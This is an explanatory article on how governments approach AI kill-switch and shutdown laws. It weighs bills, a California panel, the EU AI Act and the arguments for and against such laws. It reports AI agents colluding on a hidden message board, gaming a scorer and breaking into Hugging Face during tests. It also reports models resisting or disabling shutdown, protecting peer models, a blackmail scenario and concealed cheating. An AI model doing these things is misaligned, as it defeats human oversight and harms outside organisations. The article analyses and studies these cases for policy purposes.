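# How governments treat AI shutdown and kill-switch laws

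## What an AI kill switch means in law

An AI kill switch is any arrangement that lets people stop an artificial intelligence system quickly. The phrase comes from machinery, where a kill switch cuts the power to an engine or a saw. It has no settled legal meaning, and politicians and journalists use it for at least four different arrangements. Interest in kill switches rose in 2026, after several AI companies admitted that models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing. Some officials have drafted shutdown laws, while others, sometimes in the same country, see AI mainly as a source of growth and national power and regard limits on it as a loss.

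In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain that lawmakers who want kill switches have not made clear who would use them, what would be shut down and when that would be justified. Part of the trouble is that "kill switch" can mean any of the devices below, and a person can favour one and oppose the rest.

### Four legal devices

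A *shutdown capability duty* requires a developer or operator to keep the technical means to stop its own system. The company has to build and maintain the control, and perhaps prove that it works, but the duty does not itself require a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, contains such a duty. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to remain able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". Throttling a system means cutting its computing power, so that it works more slowly or serves fewer people.

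A *shutdown order* is a binding instruction from a public authority to limit, suspend or stop an AI system or the data centre that runs it. In November 2026 a panel of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended such a power for California. State officials could order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The order would stay in force while a court heard the company's appeal, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a report in the Arabic newspaper Al Bayan. Because an order is of little use if the company cannot carry it out, the panel also wants large developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. The US bill combines both measures as well. Under that bill,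 the company would carry out the order and officials would get no direct access to its servers, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Agency.

*Market withdrawal* is a regulator's decision that a company may no longer offer a model in the regulator's territory. For example, Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, and a provider that ignores the request risks a fine. The decision applies to supply within the EU, so copies elsewhere keep running. A model that a developer uses only for in-house research may never have been on the market.

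A *superintelligence ban* prohibits anyone from building AI beyond a stated level of capability. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a US bill that would do this and also temporarily pause advanced AI development. Klaassen and Frazier cite the bill as evidence that lawmakers fear catastrophe. Because a ban applies before the system exists, it requires no stop control, only a definition of the forbidden level and a way to tell during development that a model is approaching it.

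### Hosted and open-weight models

Whether any of these devices can work depends on where the model is. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and software that uses them to calculate an answer. The developer of a hosted model keeps the file on servers in data centres, which it owns or rents from a cloud company. Users send questions through an app, and customers' programs send them through an application programming interface (API), a connection built for software. Chips in the data centre calculate the answer, and only the answer is sent back.

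The customer therefore never has a copy of the model. The developer receives each request and can refuse it, close the customer's account, or unload the weights from the servers so that nobody gets an answer. AI agents depend on the same connection. An agent is a program that repeatedly calls a model and acts on the results, by running code or using websites, so it cannot choose its next step once the model stops responding.

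Shutting down a popular hosted model means stopping many running copies, often in several data centres and sometimes on machines owned by more than one cloud company. According to Al Bayan, the California plan therefore asks developers to prepare containment procedures with their cloud providers and have independent bodies test them regularly. The tests would check that an advanced model cannot resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. After a shutdown, the model's weights remain in storage, and the developer can load them again.

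The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and run it without further contact with the developer. The developer can take down its download page and stop issuing new versions, but it has no way to reach the copies other people already have, and usually no list of who has them. A government can order the companies it can find to delete their copies, but it cannot recall the rest. Stolen weights pose the same problem. According to Al Bayan, the California report concedes that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

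Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, encountered the difference between hosted and open-weight models in July 2026 while investigating a break-in. Its staff first sent the evidence to hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack material. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). No provider could refuse or interrupt that work, and the same would be true for an attacker using an open-weight model.

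### What can be stopped, from one account to a data centre

The table lists the measures roughly from narrowest to broadest. Cutting off a whole model or a data centre harms many people who have done nothing wrong, whereas halting a training run takes no service away from the public, because the unfinished model is not yet available.

| What stops | Who can stop it | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
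| One account | The developer; a business can also cut off its own agents | The model, for every other user. The person behind the account may open a new one or turn to another company's model |
| One capability, such as running code | The developer | The model's other functions, and rival models with the same capability |
| All use of a model | The developer of a hosted model, with its cloud providers | The developer's other models, any copies outside its control, and any software that agents have already left on other computers |
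| A training run | The developer, or the cloud company that supplies the chips | Every finished model. Saved versions of the unfinished one allow the developer to resume later |
| A data centre | Its operator, or whoever controls its electricity | Copies of the same model in other data centres. Unrelated services in the building stop too |

The middle column does not list public authorities because they seldom hold the controls. At each level, they order the company that does to act, and they can enforce the order only if that company has staff, machines or customers in their jurisdiction.

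The American proposals favor starting with measures milder than a complete shutdown. Under the federal bill, according to Anadolu Agency, officials could first have a company limit access or disable one capability, and could require it to move dependent services to a backup or to an earlier version of the model. In California, the panel treats a complete shutdown as a last resort. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot makes a commercial case for narrow measures, arguing that a business that can withdraw a single agent's passwords and access rights need not halt everything else. He writes as a vendor to such businesses, but his point about keeping measures proportionate applies at every level.

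### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Much of the legislation described in later sections followed a break-in by AI agents in July 2026. Early that month, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to measure what its models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but over the weekend of 11 and 12 July a large group of them broke into Hugging Face's systems.

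Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible. It reported that someone had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials without authorisation, but it had found no sign of changes to the public models on its platform. Its staff rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed the police. OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to a combination of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable research prototype, and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". The company later said it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and barred its researchers from using it. It also delayed some of its largest training runs.

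OpenAI then let in two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a Redwood Research researcher under contract to METR, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. OpenAI had at first said the agents were trying to obtain the test's solutions, but METR thought they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get passing marks on tasks that were often impossible. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI tools of uneven quality to read the transcripts. They accepted OpenAI's right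 to remove non-public information, but stated that they had flagged in the report anything important lost this way.

The agents ran on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI could have ended the test at any time. It began to stop the runs only on 19 July, a week after the break-in, when an alarm went off over activity inside its own network. By then agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had noticed in late May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp what this meant, and testing resumed. A legal duty to keep a working stop control would have changed little without monitoring good enough to alert staff when to use it. A market withdrawal would not have stopped the prototype,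 because OpenAI had never offered it to anyone.

Other companies soon disclosed incidents of their own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, revealed that three Claude models had accessed the real systems of three organisations during tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed the hack to a configuration error. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google maintained the model had stopped on its own before doing further damage.

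### How to read a government's attitude

Governments reacted differently to the same news. A minister's remarks in an interview are weak evidence of what the state will do, and four signs, read together, are more reliable.

Strategy papers show what a government wants from AI. The White House titled its July 2025 action plan *Winning the Race*. President Donald Trump was consistent with that title in September 2026, when he rejected limits on AI development and said, according to ETV Bharat's summary, that he worried more about losing the American lead over China. Strategy papers are easy to publish and bind nobody, so they are better evidence of a government's priorities than of the laws it will pass.

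A bill that the government drafts itself is a larger commitment, because it takes legislative time and the same officials will have to run the law afterwards. In California, for example, Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration has written its own legislation for an emergency shutdown power and wants it passed before he leaves office. Newsom may also have political motives, since he is widely thought to be preparing a presidential campaign. Much also depends on his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, who has said he will work with the legislature on the panel's recommendations.

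Backbench proposals, which are bills and amendments that individual legislators introduce without the government's support, are informative because ministers have to respond to them. According to TechRadar, the British government rejected a kill-switch amendment on the grounds that the country cannot simply turn AI off and that a domestic block would not prevent people from building or misusing models elsewhere. That objection is about effectiveness, whereas a minister who rejected the amendment because a shutdown power would frighten investors would reveal a different attitude, so the stated reason deserves as much attention as the result.

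A government's use of its existing powers is often the best evidence of its position, because enforcement is more likely to make enemies than a speech is. Where an enforcement record conflicts with a strategy paper, the record should normally count for more. In the week that Newsom's panel reported, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under existing law to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. Californians elect their attorney general separately from their governor, so the lawsuit is better evidence of his office's position than of the state's as a whole.

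A single legislator's bill ranks much lower on the scale. Any member of the US House can introduce one, and most never reach a vote. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, four months after Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor introduced it. To become law, it needs the approval of both chambers and either the president's assent or a vote to override his veto, and it lapses if Congress does not finish with it by early January. A headline saying "the US" wants a kill switch is therefore misleading, because only two of the country's 435 representatives have proposed this one and the president opposes limits. Public alarm does not amount to government policy either. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which half of American adults wanted AI development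 paused, but no such pause is federal policy. A bill's prospects can improve, however, when its sponsor gains influence. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November, which gives him a part in setting the chamber's agenda from January.

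## The argument for shutdown laws and the objections to it

The full case for a law that combines a shutdown capability duty with shutdown orders rests on five claims:

1. Advanced AI systems may act against their operators' intentions.
2. Stopping such a system quickly would limit the harm.
3. Companies will not reliably keep the means to stop their systems, or use them, without a legal duty.
4. Officials can recognise when a stop is justified.
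5. The harm that stops prevent outweighs the harm from mistaken, abusive or disruptive ones.

Supporters rarely set these claims out separately. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) quotes Lieu warning that powerful systems can "go rogue" and resist human intervention. He concludes that the federal government needs clear authority to shut them down. That conclusion also depends on what companies would do on their own and how well officials would judge an emergency, and critics have attacked both points.

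### Behaviour that operators did not intend

The incidents of summer 2026 are the most direct evidence that AI systems can act against their operators' intentions. OpenAI's agents set up a message board and broke into Hugging Face, though nobody at the company had told them to. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) also cites July tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which every frontier model tried to cheat and none reliably admitted it.

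Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reads the July attack differently. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he describes the attacker as "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it". He is partly right, because OpenAI had asked its agents to hack, but only inside a closed test. Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whether the agents disobeyed their instructions or followed them too literally. The argument for a shutdown law requires only that operators sometimes get behaviour they did not intend.

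Whether a system would also interfere with its own shutdown is less certain, and several teams tested this in 2025 and 2026.

### The shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the best-known test of whether AI models resist shutdown. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer further problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that Palisade tested thirteen models, and that the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instructions ranked shutdown above every other order.

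A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were simply confused. It rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure. The team's paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, reports that Gemini complied in 7% of runs when the instructions did not mention a shutdown, in 84% when they told the model to expect one and allow it, and in 100% when they said that the shutdown took priority over the maths. The rate stayed at 100% when the team told Gemini that it would be deleted and replaced by a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the clearer instructions, over 500 runs. The team concluded that the models had been trying to finish the task they were given. It added that Gemini often wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown notice might be a trick or part of the puzzle.

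One commenter on the post replied that this does not remove the worry. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a capable system may work out that it should avoid shutdown, a pattern theorists call instrumental convergence. A clear instruction can override that reasoning in one case, but developers cannot foresee every case. Another commenter answered that the tests show only models protecting the task they are working on, and are no evidence of a general tendency toward self-preservation.

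The narrower reading is simpler and fits the data. The difference matters to a legislator mainly because it affects the remedy. Clearer instructions would fix a misunderstanding, whereas a drive to survive would call for a stop control that works without the model's cooperation. Until the problem is fixed, an agent that keeps running by mistake can do just as much damage as one that is trying to survive.

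Prompts have a large effect in other experiments too. Thorstad describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers later traced most results of this kind to prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Without such language, the behaviour almost disappeared.

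Kahn mainly describes an experiment that did not use such prompts. Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues there and at UC Santa Cruz gave seven models routine tasks, such as grading another model, that would get the other model shut down if done faithfully. All seven protected the other model at least some of the time. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of good relations with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when another model was present, compared with 1% when it was alone. Song told Kahn that her team does not know why the models behaved this way. The team's possible explanations include role-playing, patterns in the training data, and a genuine preservation motive.

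The largest of these studies, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), found much lower rates. It inserted a request to stop at ten points in each of 150 recordings of software tasks and developer sessions, using six wordings and seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests. Each model could check whether the request came from its authorised operator. The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on real developer sessions. In the developer sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that they had work to finish.

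The team also ran a smaller set of tests in which models could not check who had sent the request. In a third set, the team hid fake stop requests in files the models were reading, and the right response was to carry on. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Did not stop, could check the sender | Did not stop, could not check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
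| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When models could not verify who sent a stop request, those that stopped most readily for their operators also tended to stop for strangers. This is a good reason for shutdown laws not to rely on sending the model a message. Unloading the weights or cutting the connection works regardless of how the model interprets the request.

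GPT-5.6 Sol almost always stopped when asked, yet it was one of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack. Evidently, a model can reliably obey stop requests and still exceed the limits of its task. The study is also limited because the researchers did not execute the models' commands in the two sets of benchmark tasks, so those results measure refusal rather than sabotage.

Two reviews advise caution about all of this evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean that the risk is low. The review found the evidence on self-preservation narrow, and no study came close to conditions of real use. Thorstad objects that a model's behaviour in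 a maths test reveals little about what it would do when a catastrophe was at stake. This objection weakens predictions that AI will escape human control, but it weakens the case for a stop control less, because even machines that don't resist being stopped, such as escalators and trains, need emergency stops.

### Speed, copies and late discovery

Stopping an AI system can be simple when people know where it is. In USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, says it could be "trivially easy" within one building or data centre, because someone can cut the power or the internet connection. Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a scenario in which a rogue AI has locked out its human controllers by changing the passwords on its own servers. Even in that scenario,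 the controllers could cut the power.

Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, argues in the same USA Today article that switching off one model may achieve little. An agent relies on a harness, a small program that calls the model. If one company cuts the agent's connection, the harness can switch to a competitor's model or to one hosted in China. Harnesses can run anywhere on the internet, so Nguyen thinks only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that an agent stops.

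Nguyen holds shutdown laws to a very high standard. A law can be worth having if it slows an attack or leaves the attacker with a weaker tool. Switching to other providers, as he describes, also requires working accounts with them, which those providers can close too. His argument is strongest against a shutdown order addressed to a single company.

Copies outside the developer's control are a harder problem. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that a stop control on a customer's own machine needs remote access, which the customer can disable. Lieu responds, in a television interview reported by Ted Lieu's office (2026), that advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, are already carrying out unauthorised hacks. His bill would therefore cover the systems behind the recent incidents, but not a stolen or published model of equal ability.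 Whether models can spread copies of themselves unaided is an open question. Uuk and colleagues found only two usable studies, and their results conflicted. On systems built abroad, Fortune (2026) quotes a supporter of regulation who concedes that global rules would be difficult but says they must be the goal.

Late discovery is the most serious difficulty, because nobody will use a shutdown switch until they know something is wrong. In July OpenAI took more than a week to trace the break-in to its own agents. By then Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion with its own defences, but an earlier shutdown could still have protected OpenAI's research cluster.

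Something similar may have happened in May. A ThoughtSpot executive writes in TechRadar that researchers have attributed more than 2,000 malicious packages uploaded to RubyGems, a public library of software components, to a swarm of OpenAI agents. The executive argues that no shutdown power would have prevented the incident. But a shutdown can be useful even if it only limits the harm. If someone had recognised the uploads early and traced them to OpenAI, the company could have cut them short, though others would still have had to remove the packages already in the library.

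### Voluntary pauses and commercial pressure

Companies did hold back voluntarily in 2026. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and later delayed some training runs after the Hugging Face attack. Perez recounts that OpenAI held back the release under protest, although no statute required it to. In July, 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to slow the automation of AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in the companies and coordinating checks on new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his proposal the same day. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark went further, telling the BBC that society might eventually want to pass rules on kill switches, according to USA Today.

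These are real concessions, but they do not show that a company would stop a popular model in time. OpenAI's delays followed a break-in or official pressure, and they affected training and releases rather than a product already in use. Amodei's proposal likewise concerns the pace of development. Perez compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Microsoft's responsible AI standard and found that none provides for halting a model already running.

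Companies have a commercial incentive not to shut down a hosted model. Doing so loses them revenue immediately and may lose them customers to competitors for good, whereas the damage from an attack is uncertain and much of it falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face. Lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation are reasons to shut down, but they come later. A company that pauses alone also bears all the losses from the pause, which may be why Amodei wants coordination. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the investor David Sacks opposed his plan.

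Perez also had two language models from different companies code about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Among the cases where a stop was possible but did not happen, those involving deepfakes, fraud or biased risk scores usually had someone who could have intervened but nobody with clear authority to do so. Those involving vehicles, robots or agents usually lacked the technical means to stop the system.

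The 80% figure probably overstates the problem, because a database of harms is unlikely to include systems that their operators stopped before any harm occurred. Many of the incidents also have nothing to do with frontier models, so the collection is weak evidence about how OpenAI or Anthropic would behave. It is better evidence that clear authority matters, since people often had the means to intervene and did not.

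A legal duty to install a control does not ensure that anyone will use it, as Perez shows with a case from February 2026. A man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside him. He died ten days later. A shutdown law would therefore need to name the person who must act and require staff to practise using the control.

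Thierer objects that a legal duty could make companies less careful. He warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", with developers doing only what the government requires instead of competing to be safest. This fear is reasonable if companies can meet the duty with paperwork, but less convincing if they have to demonstrate a working shutdown to an outside tester, as the California panel proposes. Legal minimums for stopping machines also have a long history. Perez notes that Congress required continuous brakes on interstate railways as early as 1893.

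### Judging when to order a stop

Klaassen and Frazier complain that the grounds for a shutdown are unsettled, and this is a real difficulty. Anyone can see when a person's sleeve is caught in an escalator, but an official looking at an AI incident may have only a partial log, the company's own account and little time to decide.

*AI Kill Switches*, an explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists what an official would need to know: where the incident originates, what the least disruptive measure to end it is, who controls that measure, and how to verify that it worked. In the week after the July break-in, nobody outside OpenAI could have identified even the origin, so an official with complete legal authority would not have known which company to call.

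Better information does not guarantee agreement either. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Officials pointed to a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards but, according to Perez, disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and already known, that other public models could do as much, and that nobody had shown any harm. It then trained a filter to block the method, and full access returned on 1 July. The filter suggests there was something to fix, but without a published finding, outsiders cannot judge whether the flaw justified the order.

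Even competent officials would often confirm false alarms, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 alarming reports a year, and five concern real emergencies. If its staff recognise 90% of the real ones and wrongly confirm 5% of the others, they will confirm four or five real emergencies and about 50 false ones. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises with any rare event. This is a strong reason for officials to start with a measure they can easily reverse and to keep investigating while it is in force.

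The US bill's sponsors offer two safeguards. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, according to Congressman Ted Lieu. Officials could also try the bill's milder measures before a complete shutdown. Consultation would bring in more expertise, but it takes time, and it offers little protection against a president who wants a shutdown for political reasons, because all three officials answer to that president.

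Perez proposes giving regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence a stop would be based on. In July the outside investigators needed OpenAI's invitation, and they arrived after the attack was over. A standing right of access would make officials more likely to judge well, but only if they employed people who could interpret the evidence.

### Misuse and dependence

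Thierer thinks a government kill switch is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency. He is especially worried because AI systems carry information. For example, a government that disliked a chatbot's answers about an election could declare the model dangerous. He sees a conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. According to Reason, a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch failed partly because of similar fears.

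Supporters can reply that the United States government has already stopped a model without such a law. The June order relied on export controls, and the government has not published it or stated its legal basis. A statute that set out the grounds for a shutdown and a right of appeal could leave less room for abuse than improvised orders do. Anthropic contested the June order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. But the reply works only if the new law replaces or limits the older powers, because Thierer's worry still applies if the law merely adds another power.

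ControlAI, a campaign group that helped to draft the British amendment, stresses that ministers could use the proposed power only as a last resort. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes the amendment's sponsor, Alex Sobel MP, who says superintelligent AI beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike and calls the gap between such threats and Britain's preparedness "untenable". The amendment's proposer, writing for PoliticsHome (2026), presents it as protection for critical national infrastructure. The size of the threat is a reason to prepare, but it does not show that ministers would use the power well. The phrase "last resort" states an intention, which court review, a time limit and a duty to publish reasons would help to enforce.

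The sponsors of the American bill also deny that it is hostile to the technology. "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should", its Republican co-sponsor Nathaniel Moran says in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office. Thierer, however, fears the bill would put American developers at a disadvantage against foreign ones.

Even an honest and well-founded order can hurt people who depend on the model. In June, Anthropic responded to an order meant to be selective by withdrawing both models from everyone, because it could not separate foreign users from American ones. Customers in Britain lost access without warning, according to Mondaq.

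### A hospital and an attacker using the same model

Suppose a hospital network relies on a hosted model to summarise patients' records and flag dangerous drug combinations. Attackers have opened several dozen accounts with the same provider, and their agents are breaking into a regional electricity company's computers. The provider has noticed suspicious traffic but is not sure what it means.

**Throttling** the model for everyone would favour the attackers, even though it looks like the mildest response. A doctor who needs a drug check before giving an injection notices the delay at once, while the agents can work through the night. Throttling would still give the electricity company time to respond. The provider could slow only the suspicious accounts, but if it can identify them, it can usually suspend them instead.

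**Suspending accounts** does not affect the hospitals if the accounts belong to the attackers. If the attackers had stolen a hospital's login details, suspending its account would cut off the wards, and the provider would do better to cancel the stolen credentials and issue new ones. Suspension also misses unnoticed accounts, and the attackers can open more or move to another provider.

**A full shutdown** stops every agent that uses the model, including those on unknown accounts. It also stops the hospitals' drug checks. The attackers may need only minutes to switch to another model, but the hospitals may have to test a replacement before trusting it with patients. Perez points out that stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause the release that operators want to prevent, so the law requires plants to shut down in a sequence of steps. Hospitals similarly need warning and a fallback that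 does not depend on AI.

A simple rule shows how much evidence each measure requires. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is right, *H* the harm the attack would still do, *s* the share of that harm a measure would prevent, and *C* the harm the measure would cause. Acting is better than doing nothing when *p* × *s* × *H* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C* / (*s* × *H*). The table uses invented values, with *H* set at 100.

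| Measure | Share of harm prevented (*s*) | Harm caused (*C*) | Alarm must be at least this likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle everyone | 20% | 10 | 50% |
| Suspend the suspicious accounts | 50% | 1 | 2% |
| Full shutdown | 80% | 30 | 37.5% |
| Full shutdown, many attackers switch models | 40% | 30 | 75% |
| Full shutdown, hospitals have a tested fallback | 80% | 10 | 12.5% |

With these values, the provider should suspend the accounts even on a weak suspicion. A full shutdown needs much stronger evidence, and stronger still if suspension has already removed part of the danger. A tested fallback at the hospitals cuts the probability required for a shutdown by two thirds, so their preparations matter as much as the officials' judgement. Throttling everyone is worse than it may seem for such a mild measure, although different values would change that. A full shutdown could still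 be right if the attack threatened many more lives than the hospitals' loss of the model did, or if, as Feldgoise and colleagues suggest, an agent had escaped without its operator's knowledge and nobody could find the accounts to suspend.

### The best and worst supported claims

The best supported claim is that advanced systems sometimes act against their operators' intentions. Four large developers admitted this in 2026. The stronger claim, that such systems would resist being shut down, still rests on experiments whose results change with the wording of the instructions. There is also good reason to think that stopping a model quickly limits harm when the model is hosted and someone is monitoring it. The case for a legal duty on companies rests more on their incentives than on any record of frontier developers refusing to shut a system down.

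The claim that officials can recognise when a stop is justified has the least support. In June the government and the company disagreed about the evidence, and in July officials could not have known whom to order to stop. Whether a shutdown does more good than harm depends heavily on that judgement. Suspending a few accounts by mistake does little damage, but mistakenly shutting down a model that hospitals use could lead to deaths. A duty to have a shutdown capability is therefore easier to defend than a shutdown order, because it does not require any official to make the right decision during an emergency.

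## AI as a strategic asset

Governments that oppose shutdown laws tend to argue that AI is too valuable to put at risk, and rarely base their opposition on how models behave in experiments. *Strategic-asset framing* means treating AI mainly as a source of growth, military strength or national independence, so that any limit on it counts as a loss to the country. President Trump used this framing on 13 September 2026, when a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that he wanted to keep the American lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He also conceded that the country could adopt guardrails, but named none.

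Treating AI as a strategic asset combines three aims, each of which gives a government one reason to want a shutdown law and another to resist it.

### Growth, rivalry and independence

Growth is the aim ministers mention most readily. Trump believes AI drives the American stock market, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), an Associated Press report published by CityNews. A government that thinks this way may fear that investors will not pay for a data centre that officials can switch off. Investors can also build elsewhere. Trump warned in September that data centres would go overseas if local opposition continued, as Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* reports.

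But growth also depends on customers who trust the product. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) blames slow adoption in health care and other critical sectors partly on distrust and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". A hospital has one less reason to delay adopting AI if it knows the provider can stop a faulty model and must offer a fallback.

Military and technological rivalry gives armies reasons to resist AI shutdown controls held by others and to build their own. An army that relies on AI does not want a civilian regulator to be able to disable its systems during a war, and enemy hackers could target any remote stop control. But commanders need to control their own weapons. Congress used the defence act for fiscal year 2026 to create a Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI. Its remit includes the means to override AI through "technical, policy,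 or other operational controls", according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, an entry in a Georgetown University database of AI policy documents.

Independence matters most to countries that rely on foreign AI. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that leading AI companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power during a dispute over taxes or content rules. A government worried about this may oppose a shutdown law that would burden its few domestic developers. It may also want legal authority over the foreign models its citizens use.

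Open-weight models appeal to such a government because nobody abroad can switch off a copy running on the government's own machines. The White House recommends them to American businesses for a similar reason, since users do not depend on a closed provider.

The aims can also conflict. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Brookings, a Washington think tank, identifies access to computing power as one of the main constraints on Chinese AI companies.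 Supporters of the sales say they keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology. Even so, the approvals are hard to reconcile with the view that any loss of ground to China would be intolerable.

### The competition argument

The best-known argument against a country limiting its own AI industry is that limits would slow the country down, its rivals would not slow down in return, and falling behind them would be worse than the risk the limits would avoid.

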